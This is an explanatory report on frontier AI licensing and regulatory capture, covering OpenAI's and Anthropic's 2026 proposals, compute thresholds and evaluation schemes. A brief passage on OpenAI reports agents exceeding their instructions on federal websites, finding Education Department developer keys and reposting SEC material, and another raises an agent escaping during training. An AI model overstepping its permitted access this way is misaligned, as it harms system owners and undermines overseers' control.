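# Common standards for frontier AI and the question of licensing: what AI companies propose and who gains

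## What a licence, a standard and regulatory capture are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a handful of companies train them. Over five weeks in early summer 2026, the heads of three of those companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating these models. The plans differ on how much power the US government should hold, but Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), found that they have much in common. All three men want outsiders to test a frontier model before the public can use it, and all three propose a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to models it considers too dangerous.

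Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. The suspicion crosses party lines. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A column in The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), accused the companies of trying to form a cartel.

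A company might also ask for written rules for a more mundane reason, to know what to expect from the government. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), by late June 2026 the US government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, and executives were complaining that this improvised regime was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

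### Five arrangements that people call licensing

A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. In arguments about AI, people use the word loosely and confuse at least five different arrangements.

Licensing a company means that the business needs permission to operate. A bar needs a liquor licence, but once it has one, it can add a new beer to the menu without further permission. Similarly, an AI company would need a licence to train frontier models at all. Product approval applies to each product instead. Anyone may set up a drug company, but each new medicine needs the regulator's consent before it goes on sale. A frontier AI developer would need the same consent for each model, and would face the cost and delay every time.

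Evaluator licensing applies to the people who do the testing. In Great Britain most cars need a yearly roadworthiness test, and only garages authorised by the government may carry it out and decide whether a car passes. Licensing evaluators does not by itself require developers to use them; that takes a separate rule.

Registration and disclosure rules require companies to provide information. Kleiner's *Reforming Occupational Licensing Policies* (2015) describes registration as applying to join an official roster. Disclosure is like the ingredients list on a packet of biscuits, which the manufacturer must print although nobody has approved the recipe. For AI, disclosure usually means publishing a safety framework, in which the developer explains how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or release a model. A developer could publish a poor framework and still comply.

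Voluntary certification lets anyone do the work but reserves a title for those who pass. Kleiner gives the example of financial advice, which anyone may sell, though only people who have passed the relevant programme may call themselves chartered financial analysts.

The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a licence much more broadly. It counts any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or membership as a "license". A compulsory certificate from a federal agency is therefore a licence in US law, whatever its sponsors call it. The definition does not cover a certificate from a private standards body, even if no company could survive without one.

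### How a voluntary standard becomes a de facto licence

A de facto licence is a legally voluntary standard that a company must meet to do business. A standard can become a de facto licence in four ways.

Government purchasing is the most familiar way that a voluntary standard becomes a condition of selling. US federal agencies generally buy cloud services only from suppliers that have passed a security review called FedRAMP. A cloud company that has not passed breaks no law but generally cannot sell to those agencies. Insurance can have a similar effect, though less visibly. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on many American appliances, began in the 1890s by testing electrical equipment for fire insurers. If insurers will not cover an uncertified AI developer, and large customers require their suppliers to carry insurance, the developer needs the certificate to sell to those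 customers.

Liability adds pressure to follow a standard. After an accident, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will look for a benchmark, and a recognised standard can serve as one. Meeting the standard does not guarantee a win in an American negligence case, but a company that ignored it will have to explain why.

The fourth route, access to computing power, is potentially the harshest, because a developer that cannot get chips has no model to sell, while the other three routes only lose it some customers. Cloud providers could decide to rent large clusters only to certified developers. Google both rents out computing power and trains frontier models, so it would be enforcing that rule against its own rivals. Governments could impose the same condition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest generation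 of AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme.

### Where a rule applies: compute, open weights and state law

Laws usually identify frontier models by the computing power that went into training them, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

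Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those count.)

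Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which falls between the two. The smaller model would cross it at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer near the threshold can stay below it by training for slightly less time.

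A compute threshold is attractive because it exempts almost all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. But *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs can unintentionally entrench the leading companies, because only large labs can afford to comply. Both can be right, because a threshold protects a start-up far below it but not a challenger about to cross it, which is the company the leaders have most reason to fear. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because more developers reach it as chips get cheaper, and better training methods allow a model below it to match an older one above it.

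Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A rule that requires developers to monitor their users, or to cut off access when a danger is discovered, is a nuisance for a company that sells its model through a website, but it may amount to a ban for an open-weight developer, even if it never mentions open weights.

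Preemption is the displacement of US state law by federal law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. All three chief executives want the United States to lead (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*), and none wants a patchwork of state rules. A company that asks for a federal ceiling can therefore be asking for less regulation. Suppose one state requires developers to publish a safety framework and another requires an outside audit. A federal law that required only the framework and preempted the rest would extend the framework requirement to the whole country but abolish the audit requirement.

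### The theory of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They add that industry participation is also an important part of making policy, so a company's involvement alone is weak evidence of capture.

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the classic statement of regulatory capture. It argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In Stigler's account, an industry with political power prefers control over entry to cash because a subsidy would attract newcomers to share it, while control over entry keeps them out. By his figures, import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the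 industry would have found half that sum in cash just as attractive. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main US routes, had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Critics of the AI companies still cite the board's record, as The Alpena News did in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each loses too little to make it worth finding out, while the industry has a great deal at stake. He conjectured that more concentrated industries can invest more in getting the laws they want, and frontier AI is very concentrated. But other parts of his argument suggest that capture would be harder. He found that states with a lot of livestock licensed vets later, presumably because farmers were organised customers who could resist. Many buyers of frontier AI are large companies, which would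 also notice a price rise.

Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that his statistics on trucking and occupational licences also fit the view that states regulated where the public most needed it. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which incumbents keep their barriers to entry. Carrigan and Coglianese also make a criticism that matters more for AI, which is that Stigler assumed, but never showed, that industry and public interests conflict.

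In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit immediately by raising its rivals' costs, even if none of them leaves the market. By contrast, a firm that cuts prices to ruin its rivals loses money first and may never get it back. A safety rule could hurt competitors by raising their costs. The small firms would then produce less and the price would rise. The dominant firm gains as long as the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if a compulsory test adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit and 20 cents to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by 50 cents, the dominant firm is 30 cents a unit better off after paying for its test. Salop and Scheffman's own example was a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that pushed for it.

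Fixed costs also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% at one with $100 million. A company that would bear the same costs as everyone else could still be seeking protection, because Salop and Scheffman found that even an equal cost increase for all firms can raise an industry's profits where entry barriers already protect it. The strategy fails if customers can easily switch to suppliers the rule doesn't cover. A frontier developer that wanted protection would therefore need the rule to cover foreign and open-weight models as well, so it is worth checking whether a proposal does.

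None of this requires anyone to be lying about safety. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983), then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, tried to explain why some companies feared losing the expensive rules they lived under. His model was Sunday closing laws, which Baptists support out of conviction and bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, support because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. An AI company could have both motives at once, or employ some people with each. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called the theory crude, and it does leave out the main question, which is whether the law is any good.

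Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules from being made, so an AI company that opposes licensing has an interest in the outcome too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) classifies how the industry influences regulation and finds that the most common justification is that regulation stifles innovation.

### The public-interest case

The older justification for regulation is that a business can harm people who never dealt with it. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients who suffer were not the developer's customers and had no say in how carefully it tested the model. Lawsuits can make the developer pay afterwards, but only up to what it owns. A company that could not cover the damage, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has too little reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether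 frontier developers will be in that position.

Competition makes this worse. In an example with invented numbers, two developers are each deciding whether to spend three more months on testing. If both test, each earns 10. If only one tests, it earns 4 and the other earns 14. If neither tests, accidents and lost trust leave each with 7. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does (14 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 4), so both skip them and earn 7. A rule requiring both to test would raise their earnings to 10 each, and the public would benefit from the testing.

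In this example the companies profit from regulation and have good reason to lobby for it, and the public is better off too. So a company's gain from a rule it asked for is poor evidence of capture. Better evidence would be a requirement that cannot be explained by the race, such as paperwork with no bearing on danger, or an exemption for models already on sale. Kleiner notes that new occupational licences often exempt current practitioners. The argument for a binding rule also weakens if the tests miss the dangers, or if a serious competitor is not bound by it.

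### Six questions to put to every case

1. Whom does the rule cover? A compute threshold, a list of companies and a rule for everyone who releases a model catch very different people, and exemptions for existing models favour the companies that have them.
2. Which act needs permission? It may be training, release, sale to the government or nothing at all.
3. Who writes the standard? If the leading developers do, they may write down what they already practise, which costs them little and their rivals a lot.
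4. Who judges whether a developer has met it? A government agency, an industry body and an evaluator that the developer hires have different reasons to be strict.
5. What follows failure? The consequence might be a blocked release, a fine, a lost contract or a bad headline, and only a blocked release works directly as a licence.
6. Who pays? A flat fee weighs most on small developers, and one that rises with revenue or training compute weighs less on them. Delay is a cost too, and a company with one product feels it more than a company with twenty.

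## OpenAI: from a licensing agency in 2023 to a federal test in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its position on licensing at least twice. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring prior government approval would be disastrous. In June 2026 the company proposed a compulsory federal test that could not block a model's release.

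### Altman before the Senate, 2023 and 2025

Altman first testified two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. He was more direct when Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Such an agency could stop a company from training a model as well as from selling it.

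At the hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which would have spared developers of general-purpose models from needing a licence. Besides licensing, Altman welcomed independent audits when the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, raised the idea of outside testing labs. OpenAI's 2026 plan again included audits but dropped the licence.

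*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, set out a similar scheme. It had three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. For compliance, it considered licensing frontier models and giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers. Its suggested standards included a risk assessment before release and outside scrutiny of the model, with the results informing the decision to release it.

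At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to copy the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to a transcript on Coconote. His answer is hard to reconcile with the 2023 proposal, because a licence is a form of prior approval. However, the question was loaded, and he could reject a heavy-handed process and still favour a light one. Fortune (2025) compared his 2023 and 2025 positions, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders.

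Senator Maria Cantwell also asked the four witnesses that day whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to help develop standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) gives Altman's answer as "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes. Thirteen months later, OpenAI was asking Congress to build part of NIST into the world's leading evaluator of frontier AI.

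OpenAI was more consistent about state regulation. In a 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, it complained that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules that slowed innovation without improving safety. It asked California to let companies follow federal and global guidelines and to serve as a model for other states.

### Copying the states, then overruling them

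That idea grew into the first part of OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June. OpenAI calls the approach reverse federalism. States write similar laws first, Congress copies what they have in common, and the federal law then preempts state laws on the same frontier risks. The blueprint uses California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as templates.

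The federal law would require developers to test for severe risks and explain how they manage any that remain. These include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, report serious incidents, protect unreleased model weights from theft and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as protecting children.

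OpenAI's proposal is a federal ceiling, though OpenAI wants it to be higher than the state laws it would replace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues instead that federal law should mostly be a floor and that states should be free to go further, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

The most detailed examination of the blueprint came from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup that shares OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) examined what each provision would need in order to work and set aside the question of motive. The problem with preemption is timing. SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties, and Congress could override it in a sentence, but the tests and qualified assessors that would replace it may take years to develop. If Congress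 overrides SB 53 in the same statute that creates the federal system, the state law ends before the federal system can operate.

OpenAI puts the steps in the right order by asking for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But a framework is in place on paper as soon as the president signs it, even if the federal tests are not yet running. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until they are, a condition the blueprint does not spell out. Khan also expects years of litigation over which state laws address "the same frontier safety risks", unless Congress defines the phrase precisely.

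### A test that cannot block a release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the testing. It is part of the Commerce Department and already tests some frontier models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, and let it hire quickly and use classified computers. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

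CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the whole system is. It could then recommend changes. The law would require the developer to have the model tested and to publish the findings and its response, but not to make the recommended changes. The developer would make the final decision itself, because CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments".

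Khan concludes that "mandatory" here is close to "advisory", and compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule. That may be enough for many risks, because a developer that publishes an alarming report and releases the model anyway will have to answer to its customers, and possibly to a court. It is much less reassuring for biological weapons, because bad publicity or a lawsuit can't undo an attack.

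A reasonable argument for withholding the veto is that an official who can block a model can do so for bad reasons, including political ones. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But without a veto, the system has no way to block a model.

The deadline weakens the test further. If CAISI does not finish within a period set by law, for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not propose a length for this period. Suppose it is 60 days, and CAISI has one team that needs 30 days for each model. If five developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes two in time, and the other three can be released without a completed evaluation. A developer that expected an embarrassing result would therefore have a reason to submit its model when the queue was long.

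Khan therefore argues that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. A draft House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects CAISI to be shorter of staff than of computing power, since it would compete with the labs' salaries. Khan suggests matching funding to the number of evaluations, or giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

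But an extension harms competition, because delay hurts small companies most and a firm deadline protects them from a slow or hostile agency. The fairest remedy is probably to pay for enough testers that extensions and automatic releases are both rare.

### Who would write the tests

A more basic problem is that some of the tests in the blueprint do not exist. Khan points out that the field has no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the main risks that OpenAI wants the law to address. OpenAI acknowledges the gap for recursive self-improvement and asks CAISI to fill it urgently.

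OpenAI also does not define "severe risk". It gives examples but does not say how likely or how large a harm must be, which a developer needs to know to decide whether it has a duty to act. The evaluations, the whistleblower protections and the liability rule all depend on that threshold. Khan's precedent is discouraging: Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

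CAISI would develop the missing methods with frontier developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners. The developers would also supply the measurements of their own progress. Khan considers this involvement the most durable source of influence in the plan. A law can be neutral and still favour the leading companies if they choose the benchmark that decides which models are dangerous. A developer might steer CAISI towards a test that its own safeguards handle well. It could do this without lying, because people naturally find the test they already use the most sensible.

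Excluding the companies entirely would not work either, because they have much of the expertise. Khan would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent researchers to check them and keep the final say over their content. CAISI will also have to recruit people who have worked at the labs. OpenAI proposes temporary government posts for AI researchers but does not mention the cooling-off periods or conflict-of-interest rules that Khan thinks essential.

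### Audits, government contracts and lawsuits

OpenAI proposes two kinds of outside inspection in addition to CAISI's test. Every year, a large developer would hire an independent auditor to check that it was complying with the law and following its own safety framework. Organisations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments of matters such as security, progress towards recursive self-improvement and powerful models that a company uses only internally. The technical assessments would fill a gap, because an internal model might never face the pre-release test.

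Requiring developers to use certified assessors is evaluator licensing, the closest the blueprint comes to a licence. Khan doubts that it is necessary. FedRAMP reviews of cloud services rely on private assessors because the government could not handle the volume itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, probably sooner, and without the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might make sense if the number of models grows.

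The government purchasing condition is stronger. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using any frontier system that has not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. In sensitive settings, agencies would also stop buying products built on unevaluated models. This would affect foreign and open-weight models whose developers never worked with CAISI. Khan notes that the government needs no new legal authority to control its own purchases.

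The wording requires a model to have undergone an evaluation but doesn't say that it must have done well, so a model with poor results could qualify when a safer one that nobody had evaluated could not. If CAISI missed the deadline, a start-up could sell its model to the public but might remain shut out of federal work until a recognised evaluator had assessed it. Khan warns that agencies could end up buying from a short list of incumbents.

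OpenAI addresses liability in a single sentence, proposing that the law preserve accountability for severe harms and offer no blanket safe harbour. A company could not escape a lawsuit merely by showing that it had followed the rules. This is a meaningful concession, because OpenAI would be among the most likely defendants. CAISI's published findings would make it more meaningful, because a victim's lawyer could show the court a government warning that the developer had read and ignored.

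But Khan calls it a stance, not a standard. Congress would have to decide who may sue, how careful a developer must be, and whether following the rules counts as evidence of care. Khan also objects to tying liability to the severity of the harm, since most liability law depends on whether the defendant was careless. Because CAISI cannot stop a release, what happens to a developer that ignores its advice depends largely on these unwritten details.

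### Would the blueprint keep newcomers out?

OpenAI anticipated the accusation that regulation would protect established companies. It says it wants rules that reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", and it would apply the pre-release test only to the most capable systems. A start-up building an app on another company's model would not have to take it.

Khan replies that OpenAI asserts this protection but proposes no way to provide it. The audit and the evaluation would add costs for a start-up just as it enters the frontier tier. How much that matters depends on where Congress puts the threshold and who pays, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither. Congress would fund CAISI, so the test itself might cost a developer little more than staff time. But the developer would hire the annual auditor and pay for its own security and reporting. A challenger would face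 those bills just after spending heavily on training and before earning anything from the model.

Even so, the blueprint would be an odd way to keep competitors out. In Stigler's theory, firms seek regulation to control who may enter the market, but OpenAI proposes a regulator that could not refuse anyone. The deadline limits how long the regulator could delay a rival. Incident reporting would burden open-weight developers least, because they cannot observe what happens on other people's machines, and Khan criticises the plan for this gap. If OpenAI mainly wanted protection from cheap open-weight competitors, it would presumably have closed the gap.

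OpenAI could gain more from the plan's limits on what the government can do to OpenAI. It already submits models to CAISI and publishes a safety framework, so the plan would largely turn its current practice into law. In return, it would get a single set of national rules, and states could not set stricter ones for frontier safety. Khan observes that the blueprint confines safety to catastrophes and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which impose continuing costs on a company that sells a product. Khan finds this narrow scope both convenient and defensible, since catastrophes are the gravest danger.

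In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, answered the charge more directly in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the requirements should cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He also argued that regulation would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier labs now largely set their own safety rules in private. He is right about the present arrangement, but whether a public standard would improve on it depends on how much of that standard the same labs write.

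### From national rules to international standards

Lehane's September essay went further than the June blueprint. OpenAI now wanted shared standards for when development should slow down or stop, even if that meant forgoing more capable models. It urged states to keep legislating until Congress acts, and endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of the four, and said the company had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

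The company also expanded its proposals on incidents. In June it had asked for mandatory incident reports on deployed models. In September Lehane said a developer should promptly notify any organisation whose security its model breaches during development or evaluation. An agent that escapes during training is not a deployed model, so the June wording might not have covered it.

Lehane distinguished mandatory national requirements from industry standards. The industry standards would supplement the law and would begin as a voluntary effort among the labs, with or without government support.

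OpenAI had been moving towards an international scheme for some months. In May Lehane suggested a US-led body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported. In June OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backed Appia, a project to give national and international institutions a common technical language so that they can trust each other's work. In July Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented reverse federalism as the groundwork for a US-led global framework.

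According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman used a Financial Times article that summer to propose a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The forum could enforce its standards by withholding frontier AI from those who refuse. That could be a severe penalty and, if so, the standards would work as a de facto licence. This is also the part of OpenAI's programme most open to the charge of self-interest, since OpenAI sells the technology. A rival lab with its own models would care less about losing access, unless the forum also controlled chips.

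On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* set out the company's international plan. It called for a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, and US leadership of the effort. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reported that the announcement came amid US-China talks and just before Altman addressed the United Nations. Common measurements would help a government notice that a developer had exceeded a limit, but making the developer stop is a separate power that governments would have to agree to use.

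President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping that week to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. Some had found developer keys for Education Department data, though they gathered only public information, and others had reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Within hours the company paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. According to Condon, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will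 sometimes delay its own work for safety, but it left OpenAI to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

### Limits on superintelligence

OpenAI later cited the pause as a reason for common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported their complaint that the September pause, which also covered testing, came "at a real competitive cost". They argued that cautious labs get left behind without shared rules. The public-interest case for regulation describes the same race, with OpenAI here as the developer that stopped to test.

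The essay's first principle is that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Its second is that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold. The second principle closely resembles the licence that Altman requested in 2023. Unlike the June blueprint, it puts the burden of proof on the developer and could apply to training as well as release.

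To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th correct token a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit would therefore be a perplexity that models may not go below until their developers demonstrate better safeguards.

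Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not become outdated as training methods improve, because perplexity is measured on the finished model. But the score depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so labs would have to agree on both and keep the text out of their training data. A good score is also weak evidence of what a model can do with tools or whether it will follow instructions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's scores. The essay ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

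As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that did not. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, commented on the essay in *People must remain in control of the future* and called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards before going further would seriously constrain labs if anyone could enforce it. But until the labs or their governments choose who judges the safeguards, each company will assess its own, as OpenAI did in September.

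## Anthropic: government power to block a model's release or training

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants the government to have a veto that OpenAI's blueprint does not include. In June 2026 it proposed that the US government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to stop training runs too. A year earlier the company had mainly asked for disclosure.

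### From disclosure to binding rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributed the change to timing. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous, but it was less sure what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law passed then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. So in 2025 the company supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the evidence would help legislators write better rules later. It backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026.

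Claude Mythos Preview then found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals with the same title as the essay. Amodei concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

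Amodei's essay also contains a good argument against binding rules. He wrote that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, 95% of the compliance effort is likely to go to the ones that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can at least rewrite its own list. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists five new versions between February and July 2026 in its changelog. Congress will not amend a statute that often, so a workable law has to leave most of the detail to developers or to an agency.

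### Which developers the rules would cover

Anthropic (2026) set out its plan in the *Advanced AI Framework*, a 19-page proposal written mainly for the US government. A developer would have to follow the rules if it met this test:

training compute above 10^25 FLOP AND (AI revenue above $500 million a year OR AI research spending above $1 billion a year)

The compute figure alone would exempt few serious developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, and cost about $14 million. The financial half of the test therefore provides most of the protection for small companies. Four invented companies show how it works.

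| Company | Largest training run | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded newcomer | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | None | $1.4 billion | Yes, because of its spending |
| Small lab with a large model | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | $60 million | $250 million | No, it is below both financial limits |
| Firm that adapts others' models | 10^23 FLOP | $900 million | $150 million | No, it is below the compute limit |
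| Large open-weight developer | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $200 million | $2 billion | Yes, because of its spending |

Anthropic included research spending because, with a revenue limit alone, a company like the newcomer could build the world's most capable model and stay exempt until it found customers. But the newcomer would then have to pay for compliance before it had any income, the problem Khan identified in OpenAI's blueprint. At $20 million a year, compliance would take about 1.4% of its research budget, so the cost is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

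The proposal is weakest in exempting the small lab, whose model is well over the compute limit. A terrorist could seek that model's help with a pathogen regardless of how much the developer earns. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. That would cover more efficient models, but the lab would remain exempt unless Congress also dropped the financial test.

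The firm that adapts other companies' models escapes the rules despite its large revenue, because it never does a big training run. This is reasonable if the original developer has already tested the model, but less so if the adaptation removes the safeguards. Congress would also have to decide whether the compute used to train the original counts toward the adapted model. If it does, the firm's revenue would bring it under the rules.

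Anthropic proposes no separate rules for open weights, so open-weight developers would have the same duties as closed ones but would find them harder to satisfy. Evaluators would judge the risk that remains after safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. An open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed model passed.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute is one of the best available ways to identify models that may be high-risk and deserve further scrutiny. Anthropic's test relies more heavily on compute, because a developer below the limit gets no scrutiny at all.

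### Risk reports and the people who check them

Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, follow it and certify each year that they had done so. To release a significantly more capable model, or a similar one with weaker safeguards, they would need a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and test results.

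Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The report would have to estimate how much risk remains after safeguards. Developers could remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but readers of the public version should still reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as readers of the full one. Only someone who has seen both versions can tell whether a developer has met this demanding standard.

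This is one job for the independent evaluator. Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to start engaging at least one evaluator regularly. The evaluator would get the full report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It would have to keep confidential information secret, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism.

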